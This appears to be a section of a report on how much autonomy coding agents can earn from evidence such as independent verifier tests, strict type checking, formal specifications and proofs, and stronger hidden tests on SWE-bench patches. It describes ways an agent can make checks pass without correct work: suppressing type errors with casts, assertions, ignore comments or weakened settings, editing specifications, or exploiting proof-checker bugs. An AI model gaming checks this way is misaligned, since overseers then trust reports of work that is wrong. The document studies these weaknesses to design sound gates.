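A model that never sees the code can't copy the code's mistakes into its tests. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote oracles for ten real Java faults, given only a written requirement for each. The oracles agreed more often with the requirement than with the faulty program. This is encouraging, but the researchers wrote each requirement from the developers' fix, so it described exactly the behavior that mattered. An ordinary request often leaves out the detail that the agent gets wrong.

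*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes making this separation a rule. One agent, the builder, writes the program, and its own tests are never sufficient evidence for release. Another agent, the verifier, starts in a fresh conversation and writes tests from the specification before it sees any code. It then reads the program and adds tests, partly by looking for mutants that its existing tests miss. If a test fails, the builder receives the input and the wrong result but not the test, so it can't write code to suit the test. The verifier may not repair anything. Before work starts, a person approves a list of what the tests must demonstrate, and that person decides at the end whether to release the program.

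The experiment left out the approved list and gave the verifier the specification directly. It used three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, with 46 planted faults in total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder and, except in the last row, the verifier. Each service went through the process five times.

| Who wrote the tests | What the writer saw | Planted faults caught | Mutation score |
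|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification, some supplied tests and its own program | 85.1% | 95.2% |
| Verifier | Specification only | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| Verifier | Specification and program | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Verifier, in two stages | Specification, then program | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 as verifier, in two stages | Specification, then program | 85.1% | 96.6% |

The two-stage verifier missed 4.6% of the planted faults, and the builder missed 14.9%. The verifier did better on 11 of the 46 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34. In the documents service, for example, a user who repeats a payment request should be charged only once, even after logging out and in again. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it. Two of the planted faults tied this protection, or a user's place in a list, to the login session. The builder's tests missed both in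 all five runs, while the verifier caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

Mutation score was a poor guide to which tests were better. GPT-5.5's tests scored slightly higher than those from the specification-only verifier, 96.6% against 96.3%, but caught fewer of the planted faults. GPT-5.5's poor result also doesn't support the idea that a verifier from another company is safer. But with only one pair of models, we can't separate the effect of using a different company's model from that of using one that may be worse at this task.

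The main limitation is that the builder made no errors. All 15 of its programs passed the hidden tests, so every fault in the comparison was planted. The experiment shows that a fresh verifier can fill gaps in the builder's tests, but not that it would catch the builder's own misunderstandings. Of the two miss rates in Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, it measures the one for planted faults but not the one for the builder's own faults. The verifier that read the program was also given a correct one. With a faulty program, it might have copied the mistake, as the models did with StringUtils.

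All the programs were correct, so every blocked release was a false alarm. The two-stage verifier's tests blocked 14 of the 15 programs, while the builder's own tests blocked none. Six of the 14 false alarms came only from a defect in the experiment's software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. In one run, the builder correctly diagnosed the problem and refused to change its program. Without the defect, the tests would still have blocked 8 of the 15, so a team that sent every blocked program to a person would have reviewed more than half of the correct programs.

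Some of the remaining false alarms came from tests that required behavior the specification had left open. The verifier can also ask about such gaps. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether a search should ignore case for letters outside the basic English alphabet. The verifier that saw only the specification asked about this in four of five runs, and the builder never did. A person can answer such a question before either agent writes a test based on a guess.

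## Type strictness

A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind. Unlike a test, it needs no chosen inputs or expected answers, so it can find errors in code that no test reaches. It is quick and gives the same result every time, which makes it attractive for a gate. Its weakness is that it checks the program against type annotations, which the agent can also write.

### What a type checker can and can't detect

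*To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) gives the example of a JavaScript function that should add two numbers. When the program calls it with the number 3 and the text "0", JavaScript turns the 3 into text, joins the two and prints 30. TypeScript, which adds type annotations to JavaScript, catches the mistake if someone declares both inputs as numbers. But if the annotator looks at the call and declares the second input as text, TypeScript accepts the program, and it still prints 30. The annotation is the oracle here, and it can repeat a mistake, as the models' tests for StringUtils did.

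A type system is sound if a program that passes the check can never use a value of the wrong kind. TypeScript's type system isn't sound. It lets programs mix freely with ordinary JavaScript, so even a program that is fully and correctly annotated can end up holding values that don't match their declared types.

Python ignores type annotations when a program runs. *Navigating the Python Type Jungle* (2025) shows a function that adds its two inputs, with both inputs labelled as dictionaries (lookup tables) and the result as a list. These labels are wrong, because Python can't add dictionaries, but the function runs exactly as it would with correct ones. Only a separate tool, such as mypy or Pyright, would report the problem. A gate therefore has to confirm that such a tool runs on every change and that a failure blocks the merge.

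And even a perfect type checker would miss the bus-fare mistake.

### Measuring strictness

The checker's settings are the easiest thing to measure, because a script can read them from a file. In TypeScript, for example, `strictNullChecks` makes the checker report every use of a possibly null (missing) value that the program hasn't first tested for. Without this setting, almost any value may be null, and the program can crash when it tries to use one. Another setting, `noImplicitAny`, makes the checker report an error when it can't work out a value's type, instead of giving the value the type `any`, which switches off most checking for it. For Python, `mypy --strict` turns on a group of stricter rules.

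Type-checker settings don't show how much of the code has annotations, but a team can measure this separately. *Getting Python Types Right with RightTyper* (2025) cites a study of almost 10,000 popular Python repositories in which only 7% used any type annotations. If extra autonomy required annotations, agents working on most projects like these wouldn't get it, however good the tests were.

The team can also count exemptions, which are places where a programmer has overridden or disabled the type checker. These include `any`, casts (which treat a value as a different type), non-null assertions (which treat a value as never missing) and comments that make the checker ignore a line. A raw count can mislead because whatever a program computes from an `any` value usually becomes `any` too. One exemption where data enters the program can therefore leave hundreds of lines unchecked, while another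 in a log message affects almost nothing. The share of expressions to which the checker assigns a definite type would be a better measure because it accounts for that spread.

### How an agent can make the check pass

Suppose the bus company sells discount cards, and an agent writes this in TypeScript:

```
function fareWithCard(card: Card | null): number {
  return 10 - card.discount;
}
```

The annotation allows for passengers without a card, but the code doesn't. With strict null checks on, the checker reports an error. Each of these edits makes the error go away:

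| Edit | What happens to a passenger without a card |
|---|---|
| Return 10 if there is no card | Pays the full fare |
| Return 0 if there is no card | Travels free |
| Add a non-null assertion: `card!.discount` | The program crashes |
| Cast to the wildcard: `(card as any).discount` | The program crashes |
| Add a comment that ignores the line | The program crashes |
| Turn off strict null checks | The program crashes |

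Only the first edit is right, but the check passes after all six. Counting exemptions would reveal the assertion, the cast and the comment, and comparing settings would reveal the last edit. Neither would reveal the edit that makes travel free, because its code uses types correctly.

Coding agents add exemptions from type checking. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by agents with 269 by people, all changing types in TypeScript projects. The agents added an average of 2.16 `any`s per pull request, and the people added 0.24. The agents also used more casts and non-null assertions. Products differed widely. Cursor added about two and a half `any`s for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

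The ninefold difference probably overstates how much more willing agents are to skip the check. Lee and colleagues report no adjustment for the size of the pull request, and the agents' pull requests used at least twice as many different advanced type features overall, so agents may have been making larger changes or changes that involved more types. The reported effect size (0.32 standard deviations) implies a standard deviation of about 6, which is large compared with an average of 2. A small number of pull requests probably contain most of the `any`s, so a gate could catch much of the problem by counting new exemptions in each change.

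Reviewers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6%. They accepted 25.3% of the people's and rejected 2.6%. The rest presumably had no decision yet. Among those with a decision, reviewers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the people's. Lee and colleagues were surprised by the agents' higher overall acceptance rate and suggest that reviewers may be letting type problems through, but the data don't show that reviewers are easier on agents. Comparable counts for Python seem to be missing.

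### Past bugs that types would have caught

Gao and colleagues tested how many bugs a type checker would have stopped, using a random sample of 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects on GitHub. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix, added type annotations to the part that the fix changed, and ran both TypeScript and Flow, a similar checker from Facebook. They allowed only annotations that would also suit the corrected program, since a false annotation can produce an error anywhere.

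Each checker detected 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15% (95% interval 11.5 to 18.5%). They mostly found the same ones, so a team using both would have caught only 63.

Of the 60 bugs TypeScript caught, 22 were detectable only because version 2.0 had introduced strict null checks. Without that setting, TypeScript would have caught 38, or 9.5%. This is good evidence that a gate should take into account how strict the type checker is, not just whether the project has one.

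Of the bugs that both checkers missed, 78% were failures to implement what the program was supposed to do. Another common kind was text with the wrong content, such as a bad web address, which passes the check because it is still text.

The 15% could be too low for an agent's errors, because most of these bugs had already survived tests and human review, and type errors that a developer fixed within minutes never became public bugs. It could also be too high, because the researchers knew where each bug was and how the developers had fixed it, and they assumed that a project annotates its code thoroughly and fixes every error the checker reports. Agents may also make a different mix of mistakes from the people who wrote this code.

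### Comparing typed and untyped projects

Another approach is to compare projects in different languages and see which have more bugs. The best-known attempt is a large 2014 study of languages and code quality on GitHub, which researchers critically re-examined in 2019. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) cites the original study as evidence linking type discipline to defects, and the later work for doubts about how large the link is. Such comparisons are difficult because people choose languages for different kinds of program, such as web pages or databases, and the kind of program may explain a difference in bugs that appears to come from the language.

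A narrower comparison, of TypeScript and JavaScript applications on GitHub, found worse results for the typed language, TypeScript. In *To Type or Not to Type? A Systematic Comparison*, Bogner and Merkel (2022) found that bug fixes made up an average of 20.6% of commits (saved changes) in TypeScript projects and 12.6% in JavaScript projects. Fixing a bug also took about a day longer in TypeScript. Projects that used `any` less did slightly better on the study's other quality measures, but not on the share of commits that fixed bugs. The number of `any`s in a whole codebase may therefore be a poor predictor of how many errors will escape.

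The share of commits that fix bugs can rise because a project has more bugs or because its developers find and record more of them, so a higher share alone doesn't show that types cause bugs.

Peng and colleagues used a similar measure for agents. One developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics company, worked on the same large codebase for four weeks with Claude Opus and then four weeks with GLM, a weaker model running on the company's own hardware. The table gives the share of commits in each language that were fixes. The 95% intervals come from a standard calculation on the counts.

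| Model | Python | TypeScript | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 46 of 95 (48.4%) | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 7 points (−10 to 24) |
| GLM-5.1 and 5.2 | 198 of 228 (86.8%) | 50 of 79 (63.3%) | 24 points (12 to 35) |

Peng and colleagues think TypeScript's checker exposed some of the weaker model's errors while the model was still working, so those errors never needed a separate commit. They describe neither gap as statistically significant. The calculation shows a significant gap for GLM but not for Opus, although it treats every commit as separate evidence. The commits all came from one developer, and 58 consecutive commits during the GLM period were all fixes, so the real uncertainty is larger than the calculation implies.

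The bigger problem is that the company's pipeline ran mypy on the Python as well, so this isn't a comparison of typed with untyped code. Python was also used mainly for the server and TypeScript mainly for the user interface, and servers may need more fixing. A commit counted as a fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "correct", whatever the change was.

The kinds of fix are more informative than the language gap. Only 20 of GLM's 275 fix commits and 2 of Opus's 113 repaired syntax or type errors. Logic errors, the category for any fix the keyword rules didn't place elsewhere, made up 196 and 61 respectively. Type checkers were already running, so these commits give some idea of what is left for other checks to find. In one case, the agent's connection to an internal service unintentionally inherited the server's proxy settings. The types were correct, but the traffic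 went through an external proxy and the connection failed.

### Types and the code that models write

A researcher can rule out differences between projects by giving a model the same tasks with and without type checking. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built type checking into code generation. A language model writes a program in small pieces called tokens. Before accepting each token, their method checks whether the program could still be finished without a type error with that token added. If it couldn't, the model has to choose another token.

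In one example, CodeLlama was about to pass a number called `num` to `parseInt`, a function that requires text. The method blocked that continuation, and the model converted the number to text first.

The method more than halved compilation errors when models wrote TypeScript programs from a description or translated them from another language. It raised the number of correct programs by only 3.5 to 5.5%, so a model that had solved 50 problems out of 100 would solve about 52. When the task was to repair programs that didn't compile, the number of correct programs rose by 37%, which makes sense because every program in that task started with an error of the kind the method prevents. The tests used short exercises and open models much smaller than today's leading ones.

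Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, found a similar gap with ordinary checkers. They ran mypy and Pyright on Python programs that six older models wrote for tasks requiring outside libraries, where models sometimes call functions that don't exist. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, Pyright reported errors in 62% of GPT-4's programs and mypy in 23%. On BigCodeBench, which uses a wider range of libraries, the figures were 20% and 9%, and about two-thirds of the programs that Pyright flagged had no error. Passing a type checker can therefore mean very different things depending on the tool and the libraries.

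Better tools could catch more errors, but not all of them. Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 600 cases of invented or misused library features by hand and judged that checkers of this kind could plausibly catch between 48.5% and 77% of them, depending on the benchmark. Some of the rest depend on the data the program receives. Checkers can also miss errors they could otherwise catch if a library's annotations are vague. For example, one function in the numerical library NumPy needs a one-dimensional list, but its type information doesn't include that requirement, so both checkers accept a list of pairs.

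Then they gave the failed programs, along with Pyright's reports, to another model for repair. The share of GPT-4's DS-1000 programs that ran without crashing rose from 76.8 to 82.1%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7 to 48.7%. The share that ran but gave a wrong answer therefore rose from about 29 to 33%. Repair without Pyright's reports had the same effect, so the problem isn't specific to type checking. But a crash is easy to notice, and a gate that counts fewer crashes as progress could pass more wrong programs.

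None of these experiments had a full coding agent work on one task under different levels of strictness. *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (Endoh, March 2026) came closer. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, built a small version of the version-control program Git in two stages, 20 times per language. The languages included ordinary Python, Python that had to pass `mypy --strict`, ordinary Ruby, and Ruby with the Steep type checker.

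All 160 runs in those four settings passed their tests. In Python, strict typing raised the average time from 75 to 125 seconds and the cost from $0.38 to $0.57. In Ruby, it raised the time from 73 to 187 seconds and the cost from $0.36 to $0.84. These results show how much time and money strictness added, but they can't show a benefit, because the agent could see the tests and there were no failures for types to prevent. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and acknowledges a bias, agrees that the untyped programs could contain type errors in code the tests didn't run, and that types may help more in large programs than in these, which had only 200 to 330 lines. Testing whether strictness reduces escaped errors would require tasks that the agent sometimes gets wrong, and hidden tests to detect those errors.

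### Where strict types can justify less review

On average, a type checker seems to add a modest amount to what tests catch. In the earlier cost example, an agent errs on 20% of tasks, an escaped error costs 700 and a review costs 50. Suppose the tests catch 60% of errors and the type checker catches 15% of the rest, the rate in Gao and colleagues' study. The expected loss without review is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.85 × 700 = 47.6 per task, slightly less than the cost of review. At 9.5%, TypeScript's rate without strict null checks, the loss is 50.7, and review is worthwhile. This one setting changes the decision only because the tests had already brought the expected loss close to the cost of review, and the margin is too thin to rely on.

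Strict types are a stronger reason for autonomy when the likely mistakes are mismatches between parts of a program. Suppose the bus company introduces travel zones, and an agent has to add a zone to the fare function and update every call to it. The checker will find each call that still lacks a zone, even in code that no test runs, as long as no `any` hides the call. It can also find places the agent missed when renaming a function, changing the format of a record or handling a value that may now be missing. Strict types are a good reason to let an agent do more of this work alone, provided that it can't change the checker's settings and that a person reviews any change that adds an exemption.

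Strict types are a poor reason to trust an agent with a new fare rule, a calculation or access permissions, because a wrong answer in these tasks usually still has the right type. Ruling out such errors automatically requires a formal specification and a proof.

Even in the zone example, an agent could pass the age and the zone in the wrong order. The checker will report nothing if both are plain whole numbers, but it will report every swapped call if the programmer has given ages and zones separate types that can't be interchanged. Both versions could have the same strict settings, full annotations and no exemptions, so both would score the same on the usual measures of strictness.

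## Formal specifications and proofs

A formal specification can express rules that a type can't, such as that a 12-year-old pays a fare of 5. Unlike a test, a machine-checked proof covers every age, but it establishes only that the program meets the specification, under certain assumptions. The compiler has to translate the program faithfully, the hardware has to execute it correctly, and the surrounding code has to satisfy the specification's assumptions. For example, a proved fare function can still overcharge a child if the booking page gives it the wrong age.

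The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers proved that its C code follows an abstract specification, and they stated that they assumed the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. Langley (2026) recounts in *We have proof automation now* that the team spent about ten times as long on the proof as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

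Langley thinks AI models can now take over most of that work, because once the statement is right, the form of the proof hardly matters as long as one exists. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applies this idea to production cryptographic code. Its tools translate the code from Rust into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and AI provers then write the proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, rejects any that are wrong. The method also assumes that the translation is correct, since a mistake there would produce a valid proof about a slightly different program.

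Proofs have a big advantage over tests because an agent that writes its own tests can copy its mistakes into them, but it can't get an invalid proof past a sound checker. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* presents a compiler whose code and proofs were written by Claude Code, and claims that the proofs remove any need to examine the verified code. That seems right for the code, but somebody still has to examine the specification.

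### A valid proof of the wrong fare

The table below lists five possible specifications for the fare function, in which the agent wrote "under 12" instead of "12 or under". The second column shows how many price lists for ages 0 to 99 would satisfy each specification.

| Specification | Price lists allowed | Can the agent's program be proved? | Can the corrected program be proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
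| Anyone both under 5 and over 60 pays 5 | Unlimited | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone pays 5 or 10 | 2¹⁰⁰ | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone pays 5 or 10, and the fare never falls with age | 101 | Yes | Yes |
| Passengers under 12 pay 5, and the rest pay 10 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Passengers aged 12 or under pay 5, and the rest pay 10 | 1 | No | Yes |

A score for formal specifications could measure whether a specification exists, how much behavior it constrains, or whether it matches what people want. Only the last specification in the table does well on all three.

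The existence of a formal specification or proof is the easiest property to measure, but the least useful to a gate that decides how much autonomy an agent gets. For example, any program satisfies a specification that applies only to people who are both under 5 and over 60, because there are no such people. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a mathematical example, a theorem called "primes_are_odd" that applies only to prime numbers equal to 4. Lean accepts the proof because there are no such primes, so the theorem establishes nothing about any prime. A gate can catch this particular flaw by requiring at least one example that meets the specification's conditions.

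Most codebases would fail even a test of whether a formal specification exists. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. A gate that required one everywhere would rarely let an agent act.

Measuring how much a specification constrains a program is harder, but researchers have tried checking whether the specification rules out mutants of the program. "Everyone pays 5 or 10" rules out only two of the six mutants of the fare function in the earlier table, the ones that change a price to 6 or 11. "Passengers under 12 pay 5, and the rest pay 10" rules out all six, but one of those six is the correct program. The fourth and fifth specifications are equally strict, so no measure of strictness can identify the wrong one, and someone who knows the company's rule has to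 do it.

### How well models write specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn a description in ordinary language into a specification that matches it. Agents write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, using Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Each specification has one rule that defines valid inputs and another that defines correct outputs.

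Either rule can be too loose or too strict. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a program that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number isn't there. The last column below gives the consequence for a gate.

| Mistake in the specification | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Allows too few inputs | Requires every number to be larger than the one before, which excludes lists with repeats | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeats, so the program may be wrong on them |
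| Allows too many inputs | Doesn't require the list to be sorted | A correct program that relies on sorting can't be proved |
| Allows too few outputs | Never accepts −1 | A correct program can't be proved |
| Allows too many outputs | Accepts any position of the number, not just the first | A wrong program can be proved |

The mistakes in the second and third rows waste time because the proof fails and somebody has to find out why. The mistakes in the first and last rows let errors go undetected.

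To find such mistakes, the researchers needed both examples that a specification should accept and examples it should reject, and Codeforces has plenty of each. Once a contestant's program has passed the official tests, other contestants can "hack" it by submitting an input designed to break it. If the site rejects the input as invalid, the specification should reject it too. If the input is valid and the program gives a wrong answer, the specification should reject that answer. On average, each problem had 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid ones, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones. When Verus couldn't determine whether a specification accepted an example, the researchers compiled the specification into an ordinary program and ran it.

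The agents could see three examples of valid inputs or correct outputs, but none of the examples they should reject. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

| Model | Specifications that accepted everything they should | Specifications that also rejected everything they should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
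| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications that accepted everything they should also accepted something they shouldn't. A team that tested these specifications only on working examples would have missed this. The three lowest-scoring models often failed because their specifications didn't compile, which is harmless for a gate because the failure is obvious.

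Typical mistakes in the specifications were omitting a guarantee about the problem's inputs and accepting wrong answers. For example, one specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem asked for pairs without one. Some specifications rejected right answers, as happened when Gemini wrote a very complicated rule for a problem that Opus solved with a simple one.

Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at problems that have only one right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a wrong specification. They also had the model's Python programs for 187 of these problems, and it had solved 153 of them (82%). The model also missed errors when it checked its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 wrong ones (26%).

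Stronger models than these now exist and would probably score higher. But contest problems are unusually easy to specify, since each fits in one file and its author has already tried to remove every ambiguity. The tests can find mistakes in a specification but can't show that it has none.

For now, a person should read the specification before a gate relies on it, which can still save a lot of work. In the earlier cost example, reviewing a change costs 50. If reading a specification carefully costs 1,000, it breaks even after 20 changes that no longer need review, as long as none of them alters the specification. An agent that could edit the specification could make almost any program provable, which is a good reason for Ghanem's rule that only people may change it.

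### Bugs in verified systems

Even with a carefully written specification, a proof still depends on assumptions. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. Distributed systems run on several computers that have to stay consistent with one another, and they are hard to get right.

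None of the 16 bugs were in the distributed protocols, which the proofs were mainly about, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. Faria (2017), in a mailing-list post about the study, quotes the passage that places the bugs in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.

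A specification can also leave out a guarantee that users rely on. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of a guarantee that each request is carried out at most once. Without it in the specification, a fully verified server could charge a customer twice if a payment request times out and the app sends it again.

The study found sixteen bugs in three verified systems but didn't compare them with similar unverified systems, so it doesn't show whether verification reduced the number of bugs. Tests of C compilers offer such a comparison. Around 2011, researchers at the University of Utah used a tool called Csmith to generate random programs and look for compilers that mistranslated them. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, including many in the widely used GCC and LLVM. They also found errors in CompCert,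 a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the original program, but only outside the part that the proof covered.

Both studies suggest that proofs work very well where they apply. A gate should therefore treat a change to verified code differently from a change to the shim around it, even if both are in the same repository. It should also confirm that the verifier ran to the end and succeeded, because an error in the tools could make unproven code look proven.

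### Which evidence supports a change

Few codebases are verified throughout. A team is more likely to have a proof for one part, type checks for most of it and a few hundred tests, and it has to decide whether all that is enough for a particular change. Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, proposes a method for deciding this:

1. List the properties that the change must preserve, which Goswami calls its obligations.
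2. List the available evidence and which properties each piece establishes.
3. Write down rules for combining evidence, including cases where a property needs several pieces together.
4. Have a program find the cheapest set of evidence that covers every obligation, or report that no set does.

Suppose an agent changes the bus company's refund code. The obligations might be that the program still compiles, that nobody gets back more than they paid, and that nobody gets two refunds for one ticket. If the team has a type check for the first and a proof for the second but nothing for the third, the evidence is insufficient under this method, and the change should go to a person. The team could easily miss that gap if it looked only at a score for the whole repository.

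Goswami tried the method on evidence left over from earlier work by coding agents. One Rust program had passed its build and the checks on single steps, but failed when the checks ran sequences of steps. The evidence was therefore enough only for a change that didn't depend on sequences. In a version of Pong, all 21 existing tests passed both before and after a repair, but before the repair the horizontal part of the ball's speed was 0.481 of the total, and a new requirement set the minimum at 0.5. The tests still supported the old requirements, but none covered the new one.

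In a third case, a system was safe only if it both detected invalid actions and stopped them from going through. Goswami compared the method with a simpler one that treats either of these as enough. On 267 artificial tasks, the simpler method wrongly reported sufficient evidence 135 times. That figure depends mostly on how Goswami built the tasks, since those 135 were all the tasks in the groups with such combinations. But the mistake is realistic, since Factory's 80% rule also lets a repository pass when one of two necessary checks is missing.

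The method depends on someone supplying the right obligations and rules, which Goswami did by hand. If nobody specifies that a ticket shouldn't be refunded twice, the program will still report that the evidence is sufficient. Goswami also didn't test whether agents do better work with the selected evidence.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Mathematics is the best case for relying on proofs, because people may agree on exactly what a theorem states long before anyone can prove it, and a theorem doesn't run on hardware or handle customers' data. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but nobody had put the whole proof into a form a computer could check.

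Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, announced that Claude had formalized the theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of agents working with one researcher wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The researcher occasionally suggested priorities. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote was one line, the statement of the theorem. The agents had enormous freedom, and very few people could have reviewed what they wrote.

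Checking the result took several steps. During the run, the platform checked each of the 29,511 theorems separately, taking for granted the others that it relied on. Afterwards, the team recompiled everything and built it as a single project. The build would have failed if any step had been missing or if the proof had used anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Then the team ran a tool called comparator, which, as Reservoir, Lean's package directory, explains, confirms that a proof:

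- proves the same statement as a reference file
- uses only the permitted axioms
- passes Lean's kernel

A separately written checker, nanoda, accepted the proof as well. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a long-running project to formalize the theorem, also compiled the code, ran comparator on it, and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out".

The final statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, so nobody had to check the thousands of definitions and theorems the agents wrote along the way. The agents did check one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. This saved effort, but the final result didn't depend on it, because a false statement could not have been proved.

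The reliability of a formal proof does depend on the checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a 2026 spike in bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, many of which were found because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. There are now 36 checkers for Lean proofs, so a team can run several and hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner also created a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

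### What people still have to check

Even with perfect checkers, someone has to confirm that the Lean statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because it applies to every natural number, which in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but mistakes that produce a true statement weaker than the intended one are dangerous.

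A Lean proof can compile without proving a paper's main theorem, even when nobody means to mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a gate that checked only that the Lean proof compiled would have passed all of them.

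The amount people have to read varies enormously. For Fermat's Last Theorem it is one line, because Mathlib already contains the definitions and experts have checked them. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized in October, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had checked them all carefully, and he thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem.

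That is better evidence than it may seem. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. The theorem could still be proved if a definition were too loose. Software doesn't have this protection, because an agent can write a program to fit a wrong specification, whereas it can't change which groups exist.

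Checking a proof also doesn't reveal what the agents did while producing it. Zhang and colleagues later had 1,000 agents prove the theorem again without a researcher to guide them. The agents received 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and finished in 28.7 hours. Although the result was about as checkable as work can be, each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran. Buzzard took a similar precaution before compiling the first proof, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the files on the computer that checks it.

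## Agent changes that pass the checks and are still wrong

Coverage, mutation score, strict types and proofs are stand-ins for the escape probability. Researchers can measure escapes more directly by closely examining changes that passed the checks and counting the wrong ones. Much of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent reads a problem report and submits a set of edits, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests from the developers' own fix, which are hidden from the agent, and counts the problem as solved if they all pass. This is like automatically merging any patch that passes good hidden tests.

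### Patches that fail stronger tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran additional tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the additional ones.

In one problem, the web framework Django had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test used a password that was already text. The new tests also use passwords of other types.

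A language model first wrote new tests for the reported problem, then added tests for related lines of code that no test had run. Finally, it wrote plausible but incorrect patches that passed the original tests, and added tests to reject them.

| Tests added | Problems where a passing patch now fails | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for the reported problem | 190 | 10.3 points |
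| Plus tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests aimed at plausible wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Closing the remaining coverage gaps accounts for only one of the 14.6 points. The initial tests may already have closed some gaps, but the result fits the earlier finding that mutants remain useful after coverage stops helping. Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. Of these, 47 had wrong logic, 35 fixed the main case but missed others, and only 7 had type mismatches. Stricter types would therefore probably have stopped few of the 100 patches.

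Some of the rejected patches could be correct, since a test can require a detail that only the developers' fix has. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes this problem in the original SWE-bench, and the company had experts review 1,699 problems to select the 500. Yu and colleagues found overly strict tests among their own in 53 problems and corrected them. Without those problems, there are still 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. The true number of wrong patches could also be higher than 2,184. An earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, so the count depends heavily on how good the new tests are.

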